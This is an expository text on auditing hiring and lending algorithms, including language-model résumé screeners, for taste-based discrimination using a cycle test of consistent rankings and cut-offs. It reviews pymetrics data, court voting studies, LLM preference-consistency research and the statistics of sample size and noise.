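*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found shared models at pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants by having them play online games. Different employers shared 42 of its models, and 142 pairs of employers had at least one model in common. An applicant to both employers in such a pair got the same score from the shared model. If both employers used the standard cut-off, the applicant also got the same recommendation, and the cycle test would have no disagreements to examine. But some employers split the recommended applicants into "recommend" and "highly recommend", and others used five tiers. If one employer interviewed everyone in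 the top two tiers and another interviewed only the top tier, their decisions would apply different cut-offs to the same ranking.

If a cycle appears anyway, even among applicants of one group, something other than the shared score and a fixed cut-off must have affected the decisions. Perhaps a recruiter overruled the software, or one employer also used a second screening tool. Bommasani and colleagues do not know how hiring managers used the recommendations, and think companies probably combined them with other tools. To be sure of the common ranking, an auditor should record each of the software's decisions before a person intervenes.

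Employers that share a vendor's score also share any bias in it. If the vendor's model underestimated every Black applicant, the record would still contain no cycles.

### Separately trained models from one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics records of about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 games that measured traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days.

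For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in pymetrics's database. The client influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees to include. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and in the version that Bommasani and colleagues analyzed, a score above 0.5 meant "recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications scored below that, which in such high-volume hiring usually meant that no person considered them further.

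Deb and Renou assume that decision-makers share beliefs and differ in their cut-offs. Here, every model uses the same cut-off but the scores differ. The models also predict different things, because each one estimates how much an applicant resembles a particular employer's staff. If two models reach different decisions about an applicant, their scores must differ, so a single such case refutes the assumption that they share a belief.

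The models could still rank applicants in the same order, but another experiment by Bommasani and colleagues makes that very unlikely. They drew 1,000 applicants at random, asked pymetrics to run each of them through 495 models, and obtained results for 939. Even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 models, or 11% of the total. If all the models had ranked applicants in the same order, any model that recommended the lowest-ranked applicant would have recommended everyone else too, so 52 models would have recommended all 939 people. Companies are unlikely to pay for a screening tool that rejects nobody. Cycles between these models are therefore almost certain, even though the vendor, the games and the cut-off were the same.

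The models do resemble each other. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendations, more than chance would produce. In simulations where pymetrics applicants applied more widely, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent. Bommasani and colleagues also analyzed an earlier experiment, in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Those applicants failed everywhere about as often as expected if each company had decided independently. Shared inputs and training methods evidently make rankings more similar, but the cycle test requires identical rankings.

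Bommasani and colleagues also found racial disparities, using a method that needs no common ranking. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. These gaps are too small to meet the usual American standard for adverse impact (a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's, with a statistically significant difference). When they tested each position separately, 10.6% of positions met that standard for Black applicants and 5.3% for Asian applicants. About 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to such positions. If the models for these positions had recommended both groups at the rate of the most-selected group, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have passed.

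These figures probably understate the problem, because only about 40% of applicants reported their race, and Bommasani and colleagues left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who did. The researchers also had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so the disparities alone do not establish unlawful discrimination. A cycle test on the same data would not have helped much, because models trained on different employers' staff are likely to produce cycles among both white and Black applicants.

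### Different language models reading the same résumé

An auditor can easily give several language models the same input by sending each one the same résumé, but the models may still rank it differently because their makers trained them on different text and adjusted them in different ways. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, for instance, alignment training changed how much weight models gave to sex and race. Models probably also differ in how they weigh experience, degrees and career gaps.

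Models from different companies are likely to agree to some extent. Bommasani and colleagues note that they can reject the same people, especially if they share training data, an architecture or an underlying base model. But agreement about most applicants does not rule out a cycle. Suppose one model ranks a recent graduate above an experienced applicant without a degree, and another ranks them the other way round. If each model accepts only the applicant it ranks higher, their decisions form a cycle. If both applicants are men, different cut-offs for men and women cannot be the cause.

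Two employers that use the same language model are closer to the ideal, though the employers' instructions may change more than the cut-off. An instruction to reject doubtful applicants might make the model stricter with everybody, or it might make the model give more weight to career gaps, which would also change the ranking. The auditor can check for a changed ranking by looking for cycles among otherwise similar applicants from a single group.

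### Systems that buy different data

Lenders often supplement an application with data from outside companies. If they use different suppliers, their systems can receive different inputs for identical applications, and the auditor can't see the added data.

Suppose two men submit equally good applications to two lenders that have the same rules and cut-offs but buy data from different suppliers. One supplier has a record of a default only by the first man, and the other has one only by the second. Each lender would then accept the man the other rejects. This is a cycle within one group. It shows that the lenders rank these men differently, but it is not evidence of how they treat women.

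The auditor could ask both lenders to decide from the application form alone. Both systems would then have the same information, but the auditor would be testing versions of them that real customers never encounter. Fictitious applicants raise a similar difficulty. An outside supplier will have no record of them, so each lender's decision will depend partly on how its software treats a missing record.

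### Judges who hear the same case

Human decision-makers with the same evidence do not reliably agree on a ranking either. Sigstad found that the order of strictness was reversed in 35% to 49% of disputed cases at the São Paulo Appeal Court, Brazil's Superior Court and the US Supreme Court. The São Paulo judges Castro and Coelho, whose votes formed sixteen cycles, are an ordinary pair, with the median difference in strictness among judges ranked next to each other at that court.

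The São Paulo sample consists of contested cases, because an appeal reached five judges only if one of the first three had dissented from a ruling against the defendant. Sigstad tested whether the cases most likely to reach five judges were also the most likely to break the order of strictness, and found only a small, statistically insignificant relationship. Judges also influence one another. Based on their separate voting records, pairs of judges in São Paulo should have disagreed in at least 7% of appeals, but on ordinary three-judge panels they disagreed in only 0.6%. Discussion can therefore conceal differences in how judges rank cases, so auditors should collect each system's decisions separately.

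Sigstad was mainly interested in whether researchers can use differences between strict and lenient judges to measure things such as the effects of imprisonment. That requires only a weaker condition, that in each case the judges who vote with the prosecution are stricter on average than those who do not. In the courtroom where Castro and Coelho sat, the five judges voted with the prosecution at rates of 42%, 59%, 71%, 73% and 83%. Suppose the judges at 59%, 73% and 83% vote with the prosecution in some case, and the other two do not. The judge at 59% has been harsher than the one at 71%, which breaks the strict order. But the three who voted with the prosecution have an average rate of about 72%, and the other two about 57%, so the weaker condition still holds.

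Sigstad found that this weaker condition failed much less often, in 11% of cases at the São Paulo court, 9% at Brazil's Superior Court and 4% at the US Supreme Court. BI Norwegian Business School explains that most of the individual reversals cancel out. This is reassuring for researchers who study the effects of sentences, but it doesn't help someone running the cycle test, because a single pair of opposite disagreements contradicts the model even if strict judges are usually strict.

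The court data also show how easily an auditor could overlook the problem. When decision-makers handle different cases, researchers often check whether the same people are strict in every category of case, which Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe as an informal check. Sigstad tried it on the court data after discarding the information about which votes belonged to the same case. Judges who were strict in general were also strict within categories such as drug and property cases, so the check did not detect the problem. A finer version compared neighbouring judges on the São Paulo panel with the most cases. Five of the 16 comparisons went in the wrong direction, but none was statistically significant. Sigstad concludes that the standard tests were too weak to detect the reversals at these sample sizes. Similar acceptance rates across job categories would therefore be weak evidence that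 two hiring systems rank applicants the same way, so an auditor should compare their decisions on the same cases.

### Differences in accuracy

The ranking can fail even when decision-makers want exactly the same thing, if some read evidence better than others. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (Mungan, 2026) shows this for judges who apply Bayes' rule to their own noisy signals.

The result depends on two conditions. The signals must be symmetric, which means that evidence reveals guilt as clearly and as often as it reveals innocence. The judges must also have weak presumptions, where a presumption is the decision a judge would make with no evidence at all. In the notation of the lending example, with q for the expected share of good applicants, a lender approves a file if

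a / b > (L / R) × (1 − q) / q

When the right-hand side is 1, the lender has no presumption. With L = 5, R = 1 and q = 60%, the right-hand side is about 3.3, so the lender presumes against lending and needs a fairly strong file to approve a loan. An employer who minds both mistakes equally and expects half the applicants to be productive has no presumption.

A judge with symmetric signals and no presumption convicts the innocent at the same rate as they acquit the guilty. A more accurate judge of this kind therefore convicts more of the guilty and fewer of the innocent, so such judges can't be ranked by strictness. In Mungan's example, three judges decide whether defendants are liable for negligence, and 60% of the defendants were negligent.

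| | Share of negligent defendants found liable | Share of careful defendants found liable | Share of all defendants found liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 95% | 5% | 59% |
| Judge 2 | 70% | 30% | 54% |
| Judge 3 | 55% | 45% | 51% |

Judge 1 finds the most defendants liable and so would look the strictest, but is the least likely to find a careful defendant liable. This violates even the average order. If Judges 1 and 3 had decided the same 1,000 cases, Judge 1 would have found liable at least 240 negligent defendants whom Judge 3 cleared, and Judge 3 would have found liable at least 160 careful defendants whom Judge 1 cleared. Each of the 240 cases forms a cycle with each of the 160.

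Two lending models that differ in accuracy could produce the same pattern without any difference in their objectives or in how they treat the groups. If the less accurate model is especially poor at assessing women, perhaps because its training data included few of them, there may be many more cycles among women than among men. That would reveal a real problem with the model, but it would not show that either lender was harder on women.

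Mungan cites evidence that this can happen. Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who made more false diagnoses of pneumonia from X-rays also missed more real cases. Mungan also suggests that the average order may have held in Sigstad's courts partly because criminal judges start from a strong presumption of innocence. The average order can hold when differences in judges' presumptions outweigh differences in how well they read evidence, although Mungan notes that even large differences in presumptions may not be enough. Employers and lenders may have weaker or less predictable presumptions, so the figures from criminal courts could be too optimistic for them.

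### When the order of cases matters

Systems can also form different beliefs because they processed different earlier cases, or the same cases in a different order. Deb and Renou require a common order only when decision-makers use what they learn from one applicant to assess the next.

Software often meets the simpler condition. If a model stays fixed and handles each file as a separate query, earlier files cannot affect its decision, and the auditor can submit the cases in any order. For example, a pymetrics model always gives the same score to an applicant's stored game results, which is why Bommasani and colleagues could rerun old applications.

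A language model can lose this independence if the auditor pastes several résumés into one conversation. The model adapts its answers to earlier material in the conversation, an ability known as in-context learning, so an average candidate may look weak after three excellent ones. Some products also have a memory that carries information from one conversation to another. The auditor should turn this memory off and start a new conversation for every applicant. If employers assess applicants in batches, the auditor can instead send every system the same batches in the same order. The systems then receive the same information, but they may still adapt to it differently.

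Retraining is harder to deal with. Suppose two lenders update their models every month using their own customers' repayments. The more lenient lender sees whether borrowers rejected by the stricter one repay, so the two gradually acquire different evidence, even if they began with identical models and the same people apply to both. Deb and Renou's model allows decision-makers to learn from results, but only if all of them see the same results. An auditor can avoid the problem by having every system decide all the cases before its next update. With historical logs, the auditor needs the update dates and should compare only decisions made between updates, when both models were fixed.

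To find out whether order matters, the auditor can submit the same cases twice in different orders. If a system repeats its decisions when the order stays the same but changes them when the order changes, it is carrying information from one case to the next.

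## Checking that each system's cut-off stays fixed

Two systems can rank every applicant in the same order and still produce a cycle if one of them becomes stricter halfway through the audit. Deb and Renou's model excludes this by giving each decision-maker one cut-off for all cases. For a machine, stable preferences mean only this, so the auditor has to establish whether a language model applies the same cut-off to every case in the comparison, not whether it wants anything.

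An auditor who tests men and women separately is looking for a difference between the system's cut-offs for the two groups, but within each group the cut-off has to stay the same throughout the audit. If something other than sex moves the cut-off between the men's cases and the women's, the result can look just like discrimination.

If cut-offs could move freely, every record would fit the model. For example, we could suppose that each applicant had a 50% chance of being productive, and that each system's cut-off was 40% whenever it accepted someone and 60% whenever it rejected someone.

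But when two systems share beliefs, a moving cut-off can cause a cycle only by changing which system is stricter. For a cycle to form, A's cut-off must be lower than B's for the case that only A accepts, and higher for the case that only B accepts. Two lenders that both raise their cut-offs by ten points in a recession will not cause a cycle, and neither will a lender that goes from 50% to 65% while its competitor stays at 70%. Systems that are about equally strict are most at risk, since a small movement can reverse their order. Unfortunately, comparing these systems is also most likely to reveal discrimination.

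### What moves a cut-off

Some changes to a cut-off are deliberate. In the lending example, the bank loses 5 from a default and 1 from refusing a good borrower. If the profit on a good loan halves, the loss from refusing a good borrower falls to 0.5, and the bank's cut-off rises from 5/6, or about 83%, to 5/5.5, or about 91%.

An update to the software can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Suppose a vendor retrains its model and the new version scores everybody 0.05 lower. An employer that keeps its threshold at 0.5 will now reject people it would have accepted before the update. An employer that rents a language model may not know about the change, because the provider can replace the model without changing its name.

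Employers can also edit a language model's instructions, and small edits may matter. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, put 23 general questions to commercial models and then gave them concrete choices on the same themes. For example, they asked whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, then had the models choose "she" or "he" for a nurse and for an engineer. For GPT-4.1, the share of answers that followed a given principle differed by an average of 37 percentage points between the general questions and the concrete choices. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the average difference was about 36 points. These figures overstate the effect of wording, because some concrete choices also changed the stakes. In one pair, a self-driving car could save five pedestrians by hitting one person in the first version and two people in the second. A decision-maker with fixed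 preferences could reasonably answer those differently.

Random sampling is a further source of movement. A language model computes a score for each possible next word, and the software then draws a word at random, favouring those with high scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the only possible answers are yes and no,

probability of yes = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/τ))

where g is the score for yes minus the score for no, and τ is the temperature. With g = 1, the model answers yes 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.2. With g = 0, it answers yes half the time at any temperature.

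Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this procedure is equivalent to adding a new random amount to each score and then picking the answer with the higher total. Economists have used the same formula since the 1970s to model people whose choices are partly random. In effect, the cut-off shifts slightly before every decision, so borderline cases may not come out the same way each time, though clear cases almost always will.

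Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option to a different position in a menu can change how strongly a model favours it. This is mostly harmless if every prompt lists "accept" and "reject" in the same order, because any general tendency to choose the first option is then part of the system's fixed cut-off. If the order varies from case to case, the cut-off can vary too. Researchers often shuffle options to cancel out position effects, but doing this in the main run of a cycle test moves the cut-off at random.

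### Limited places

Employers usually have a fixed number of jobs or interview slots to fill, so how good an applicant has to be depends on how many places there are and who else applies. Suppose two employers score applicants the same way and take the highest-scoring ones until their places are full. Two men apply in the first round and two women in the second. Employer 1 has one place in the first round and two in the second, while Employer 2 has two and then one.

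| Round | Applicant | Score | Employer 1 | Employer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.9 | accepts | accepts |
| 1 | Man | 0.7 | rejects | accepts |
| 2 | Woman | 0.8 | accepts | accepts |
| 2 | Woman | 0.6 | accepts | rejects |

The man with 0.7 and the woman with 0.6 form a cycle. There is no cycle among the men alone or the women alone, but Employer 2 is more lenient among the men and Employer 1 among the women. Deb and Renou treat this reversal, which their six applicants also show, as suggestive evidence of taste-based discrimination, but neither employer here considered anyone's sex.

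Seeing the scores would not have helped the auditor much. Employer 2's decisions fit a single cut-off of 0.65. Employer 1 turned down a man who scored 0.7 and took a woman who scored 0.6, so an auditor who did not know about the places would probably accuse Employer 1 of favouring women.

In Deb and Renou's model, accepting one applicant never makes it harder to accept another. They allow for decision-makers who plan ahead, but only if the plan amounts to a fixed cut-off. An employer with two places left and a month of applications still to come has no fixed cut-off. Neither does a lender with a monthly budget, which may refuse someone in the last week whom it would have accepted in the first.

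The auditor can avoid the problem by comparing only decisions from the same round. If both employers choose from the same applicants using the same score, the one with fewer places accepts nobody whom the other rejects. A cycle within a round therefore needs some other explanation. However, the auditor can learn about the effect of sex from this comparison only if each round includes both men and women.

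Some software avoids the issue by recommending everyone who scores above a threshold, however many people apply. The pymetrics models did this. The number of places matters only when a recruiter later chooses among the recommended applicants.

### Revealed-preference tests of neural networks

All of this assumes that an AI system has a cut-off. A language model that answers yes or no might give answers that no stable preference could explain. Engineers at Cornell University have used methods from economics to test two kinds of AI system for this problem.

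In *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) studied 200 neural networks of five designs, which sorted small pictures into ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. They asked whether the networks behaved like people for whom attention takes effort, and who decide how much attention to give before choosing the answer with the highest expected utility. The utility function gives the value of each answer for each true category, such as the value of calling a cat a dog.

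The comparison covered 20 networks of each design, trained for between 10 and 200 passes through the training pictures. The test requires that no other answer have a higher expected utility, given what a network's answer reveals about the true category. It also requires that no network could do better, after subtracting the cost of attention, by using another network's way of paying attention.

All five designs passed, but each of the 20 networks could have its own utility function, which weakens the result as evidence of fixed preferences. When Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy made all 20 share one function, the networks still passed, but the average margin was about a twentieth as large.

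The utilities are also hard to interpret, since many different sets of them fit the same answers. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy pick the simplest set. For one design, VGG16, that set makes correctly identifying a truck worth over 100 times as much as correctly identifying a ship. But in their results for a slightly different training schedule, the ship is worth about 12 times as much as the truck. The order may therefore depend more on how they chose among the sets than on anything the networks have in common.

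This test requires far more information than the auditor has. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy knew the true category of every picture, and they used the probability that each network gave to each category, not just its final answer. They also had to assume that the networks shared the same cost of attention and differed only in their utilities. The test needs more than one network, because any behaviour by a single network would pass.

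Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, applied the same two conditions to agents built on language models. Their version needs only answers from the agent, which brings it closer to an audit, but it also needs the truth about each case. The answers must come from at least two environments, and the utility function may change between them. In their example, an agent rated the level of hate speech in a text from 0 to 5. From 200 pairs of true level and answer, they estimated that the agent valued correct ratings most, especially correct ratings of the most toxic texts. The sample averaged fewer than six pairs for each of the 36 possible combinations of true level and answer, and Jain and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that finite samples introduce errors into the estimates.

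Although an analyst can write a text to represent a chosen level of hate speech, nobody can write a CV that is sure to belong to a good employee. To use this test on hiring software, an auditor would have to know how well every applicant would have done the job, including those who were not hired. Even then, a pass would not show that the system's cut-off stayed fixed between environments, because the utility function may also change from one to another.

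### How stable language models' choices are

More recent studies test whether a language model's choices are consistent with one another, and their results differ by task. In 2023, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between two goods and scored how closely its choices fit one fixed set of preferences, with 1 being a perfect fit. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that the model averaged above 0.997 in each of four areas (risk, time, sharing with others, and food), higher than people score in similar experiments. But with only two goods and fairly few budgets, there was limited room for contradictions. In a 2025 study by Wen, telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its choices much less consistent.

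Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models by having them choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. The models almost never chose an investment that was worse in both respects, and a model that preferred X to Y and Y to Z also preferred X to Z. But the strength of a preference could shift when the researchers moved an option or added a third investment that was clearly worse. This shift showed in the models' choices only when two options were nearly equal in value.

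This is encouraging for most cases, but the cycle test depends on the least stable ones. If two systems share beliefs, a discordant case lies between their cut-offs, so it is borderline for both when the cut-offs are close. Buchanan and Foster also made the models answer with a single token (a word or part of one), without reasoning first. Models that reason before they answer might behave differently.

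*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on 960 investment questions. Each question offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. Some questions included a deadline of between one and five years, which only the $20,000 could meet. On these, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, chose the larger sum 47–53% of the time, even though it would arrive too late. This near-even split came from the model's sensitivity to which option was listed first, rather than from indecision between the two sums. The size of the larger sum and the labels on the options made almost no difference.

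Only commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave coherent answers 95–100% of the time, and the smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that broke down at longer deadlines. These questions have a right answer, so the scores partly measure reasoning ability. But when there was no deadline, the same Qwen model kept its preference after the researchers swapped the options. An auditor therefore can't assume that a system that is stable on one kind of question is stable on another, and should test stability on the cases in the audit.

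*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers to two types of question about flights, apartments and hotels. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $400 for flight X and $450 for flight Y, and both cost $350. Y is then the better offer by $50, so if someone asks the model directly how much Y's price would have to change to make the offers equally attractive, it should answer that the price would have to rise by $50.

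Ford and colleagues put 300 such questions to each of six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and asked each question 15 times to average out random variation. They divided the questions into nine groups and tested whether any single set of values could explain a model's average answers in each group. For five models, no set of values could explain the answers in any group. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, this was true of four groups. Qwen also had the largest average misfit for flights and hotels, so it probably did better only because its answers varied more, which makes contradictions harder to establish.

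Depending on the model, the two types of question gave significantly different values in 42–88% of the comparisons but favoured opposite offers in only 2–13%. An auditor who sees only yes-or-no decisions would miss most of these inconsistencies, and most of them would not matter. The auditor should still put every case to every system in the same form, because if one system judges applicants one at a time and another picks the better of two, a cycle might come from the form of the question.

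*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) briefly reviews revealed-preference tests of language models in budgeting, consumer choice, moral choice and decisions under uncertainty. Models can look rational in some narrow areas and fragile in others, and the results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. Rawat concludes that such tests are useful for diagnosing a particular trained system but do not show that language models have a stable utility function. The cycle test requires only that one version of each system, with one set of instructions, keeps the same cut-off for one set of cases, and an auditor can check this.

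### Checks, in order

The auditor should first record the provider, the exact model version, the instructions, the temperature, the order of the options and any threshold, and keep them the same for the whole run. Ford and colleagues also recorded limits on answer length and reasoning settings, both of which could affect a decision. If the version or the instructions change partway through, the auditor should start the run again. The cycle test is unsuitable for historical logs if nobody knows when the system changed.

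Next, the auditor should submit identical cases several times, including some borderline ones. Each repeat needs a new conversation because, as Gu and colleagues warn, a model tends to stay consistent with its earlier answers in the same conversation. The auditor can compare how often each system disagrees with itself and how often the two systems disagree with each other. Suppose A and B disagree on 8% of cases, and each reverses its own decision on 8% of repeats. Two copies of a single noisy system would produce the same figures, so the disagreements are not evidence that A and B differ, and the audit should stop. If each system disagrees with itself much less often than it disagrees with the other, the auditor can continue and allow for random error in the analysis.

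For the third check, the auditor rewords the instructions without changing their meaning, swaps the order of "accept" and "reject", and resubmits a sample of cases. If a system becomes slightly stricter or more lenient with everyone, the audit can go ahead with the employer's usual wording. The audit should stop if swapping the options reverses many clear decisions, as it might with the Qwen model in Rios-Sialer's study, because the system is then responding to the layout more than to the applicant. It should also stop if an equivalent wording changes which of the two systems is more lenient towards men or towards women, because a reversal between the groups would then depend on an arbitrary choice of words.

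At the end of the run, the auditor should resubmit some of the earliest cases from each group. Suppose that repeating 100 cases at the start changed three decisions. If 12 decisions have changed by the end, 11 of them from accept to reject, the system has become stricter. The auditor should then stop, discard the run and look for the cause. The auditor should also mix men's and women's applications throughout the run. If all the men came first, a system that gradually became stricter would appear to have a higher cut-off for women.

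Finally, the auditor needs a record of each employer's capacity (how many places or how much money it had) at the time of each decision, and of which applicants were competing. If capacity may have changed between the cases and nobody recorded it, the audit should stop. If capacity is known and every cycle involves cases from different rounds, the auditor should not treat the cycles as evidence of discrimination. A system may also behave differently during an audit, so the auditor should compare its answers with records of its decisions about real applicants.

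## Collecting the decisions and running the test

Under Deb and Renou's theorems, a single cycle contradicts the model, however many other decisions fit it. Real systems sometimes decide the same case differently for no reason. An auditor who applies the theorems literally will therefore clear most pairs of systems after six cases and condemn almost all of them after a thousand. The procedure below adds repeated runs and some simple statistics:

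1. Choose two or more systems that have passed the checks on rankings and cut-offs, preferably ones that are about equally strict.
2. Assemble cases that every system can decide, and record each applicant's group.
3. Put every case to every system at least twice, in separate conversations, and record each yes or no.
4. From the first run, count the cases in each group that only A accepts and those that only B accepts.
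5. Within each group, check whether random errors could explain all the cycles.
6. If they could, compare which system is more lenient with each group.

As nobody seems to have published such an audit, the numbers in this section are made-up illustrations unless a sentence names a study.

### Finding a second system

Another client of the same vendor is a natural choice if both clients use the same score with different cut-offs. But ordinary records may contain too few people who applied to both. More than half a million people in the pymetrics data applied to more than one position, but Bommasani and colleagues found that very few applied to two employers that used the same model. The auditor would probably need the vendor to rescore one employer's applicants with the other's settings.

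An auditor with only one language model could run it with strict instructions and then with lenient ones. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) did something similar in another field in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, where five models judged whether AI agents had behaved safely in 200 recorded tasks, first under a strict policy and then under a lenient one. Between 64 and 141 verdicts per model changed from unsafe to safe. Only one verdict changed the other way, and it came from GPT-5.4-mini. Under the two policies, each model behaved almost exactly like two systems that rank cases the same way but use different cut-offs.

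This makes the comparison useless for detecting taste-based discrimination. If the lenient version accepts everyone the strict version accepts, it is more lenient toward both men and women, whether or not the model discriminates against either group. The instructions are more useful for bringing one model's acceptance rate close to that of another company's model.

Even for that purpose, the auditor should measure the effect of the instructions in a trial run. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of other people's solutions and found that telling LLaMA-3.1-8B to be lenient made it accept wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, so it was in effect judging something other than correctness. Qwen3-14B hardly responded to any of six such instructions. Stating the cut-off as a number may not work either. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gave open models the probability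 that an answer was right and a threshold for giving that answer. When the stated threshold rose by 40 percentage points, the threshold that OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 models actually applied rose by only 7–31 points, and for Tulu 3 it fell.

Two different language models are easier to find but less likely to share a ranking. They can also differ in strictness. On the résumés in *HALF* (2025), a set of fairness tests, o4-mini accepted 19% of applicants, GPT-4.1-mini 35%, GPT-4.1 36%, and DeepSeek-V3 and several Llama models 48–51%. The gap between o4-mini and these Llama models is so wide that only extreme discrimination could make o4-mini the more lenient of the two for one group. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini would make a better pair.

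Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) released the prompts for the hiring experiment in *Monocultural Biases*, which provide a ready-made set of cases. The experiment covers ten open models and 76 occupations and varies the applicant's race, sex and age. The main version does not suit the cycle test because it makes each model choose between two applicants. Such a choice involves no cut-off, and two systems with the same beliefs would always pick the same person. But a second version asks the model to rate a single applicant from 1 to 10, and Deb and Renou's result for ordered answers covers ratings.

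Age would be a poor trait to test with these models, because a bias that every system shares may produce no reversal. In the main version, the finished models were all less likely to choose older applicants, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points.

### Choosing and recording the cases

The men's and women's files do not have to match. The auditor needs plenty of borderline applicants, because systems rarely disagree about very strong or very weak ones. A trial run on a few hundred files will show which kinds of applicant the systems disagree about. The auditor should then collect new files of those kinds, since reusing only the files the systems disagreed about would distort the counts.

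Public collections of CVs often hide the applicant's sex. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, used two such collections. One contained no names, and the other had a female placeholder in place of the names. The researchers added a line to the top of each CV in the first collection, giving either a name or a trait such as "Gender: Female". An auditor can do the same and assign the sexes at random, which spreads strong and weak applicants about evenly between the groups. This matters if one system makes more random errors than another.

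The auditor should record the decision the employer would act on. A score is not a reliable substitute because, as *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) notes, a language model may change a résumé's score without changing its recommendation.

Shortlists are much noisier than decisions about individual applicants. Ul Haq and colleagues scored 572 CVs seven times with each of four models. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol were ordinary language models, while JEV and Laya were built to return decisions without writing text.

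| | Verdicts that differed from the model's usual verdict on that CV | Members of the usual top five missing from a given run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 5.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| JEV | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Laya | 0% | 0% |

Laya was perfectly consistent but barely better than chance at identifying suitable applicants, so consistency is not evidence of quality. An auditor can't always remove the noise by setting the temperature to zero, because the two GPT models accept only the default temperature when they reason before answering.

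### How little a small sample proves

Suppose two systems ignore the files and flip a coin for every applicant. Each case then has four equally likely results: both accept, both reject, only A accepts, or only B accepts. The record has no cycle if "only A" never occurs or "only B" never occurs. Over T cases, each of these has probability (3/4)^T. Adding the two counts records without any disagreement twice, and those have probability (1/2)^T, so

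chance of no cycle = 2 × (3/4)^T − (1/2)^T

Decisions made by coin flip pass the cycle test 34% of the time with 6 cases and 0.6% of the time with 20. Economists call the share of random records that fail a test its Bronars power, which here is 66% with 6 cases and 99.4% with 20. The measure also appears in Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*.

The discrimination test is just as easy to pass by accident. With three men and three women, coin flips produce no cycle within a given group 71.9% of the time, and no cycle within either group 51.7% of the time (0.719²). In 34.0% of all records, the pooled data has no cycle either. That leaves about 18% with a cycle only in the pooled data, the same "taste-based" pattern as Deb and Renou's six applicants. With ten men and ten women, that 18% falls to 0.6%.

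Systems that decide by coin flip are easy to detect, however, because they disagree on half of all cases. Two systems that disagree on only 10% of cases, equally often in each direction, have a 60% chance of avoiding a cycle over 20 cases and about a 1% chance over 100. Simulations in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) suggest that small or moderate samples can detect large departures from rational consumer choice. An auditor who expects a small departure needs more cases.

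### Why large samples contain cycles anyway

Suppose that A and B are identical copies of one system, and that each makes a random error on 2% of cases. They disagree whenever exactly one of them errs. In 1,000 cases, there are about 20 that only A accepts and about 20 that only B accepts (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98 each). Since every case that only A accepts forms a cycle with every case that only B accepts, the record contains about 400 cycles, even though the copies have the same beliefs and cut-offs. Economists have the same problem with shopping data, where Kashaev (2018) and a co-author showed that analysts who ignore measurement error may reject utility maximisation too often.

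It is more useful to measure how far a record is from having no cycles. The Houtman–Maks index (1985) is the smallest number of observations an analyst would have to remove to make the rest consistent. It suits hiring and lending because it only counts cases. Some other indices listed in *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024), such as Afriat's, depend on shrinking a shopper's budget, so they don't fit yes-or-no decisions, which have no budget.

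He and Hu (2026), in *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index*, point out that calculating the index for consumer data is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast for every large data set. The calculation is trivial for two systems that make yes-or-no decisions. Every cycle needs one case from each list of discordant cases, so the auditor removes the shorter list. For the São Paulo judges Castro and Coelho, removing the two cases in which Castro was stricter eliminates all sixteen cycles.

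Sigstad measures the departure for a pair of judges in the same way, as the smaller of the two disagreement rates. This figure is slightly too low on average, because when two judges are almost equally strict, which rate is smaller may depend on chance. For Castro and Coelho, the bias is about 0.02 percentage points.

With three or more systems, the auditor tries every possible order of the systems, from most lenient to strictest. A case fits an order if every system that accepts it is more lenient than every system that rejects it. The auditor calculates the index from the order that fits the most cases. Five systems have only 120 possible orders, so a computer can try them all.

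### How many cycles noise can explain

The second run of each case shows how much of the departure could be random. Suppose that A is at least as likely as B to accept each man. If A accepts a particular man with probability a, and B does so with probability b, then b is no larger than a, and

chance that only B accepts = (1 − a) × b ≤ (1 − a) × a

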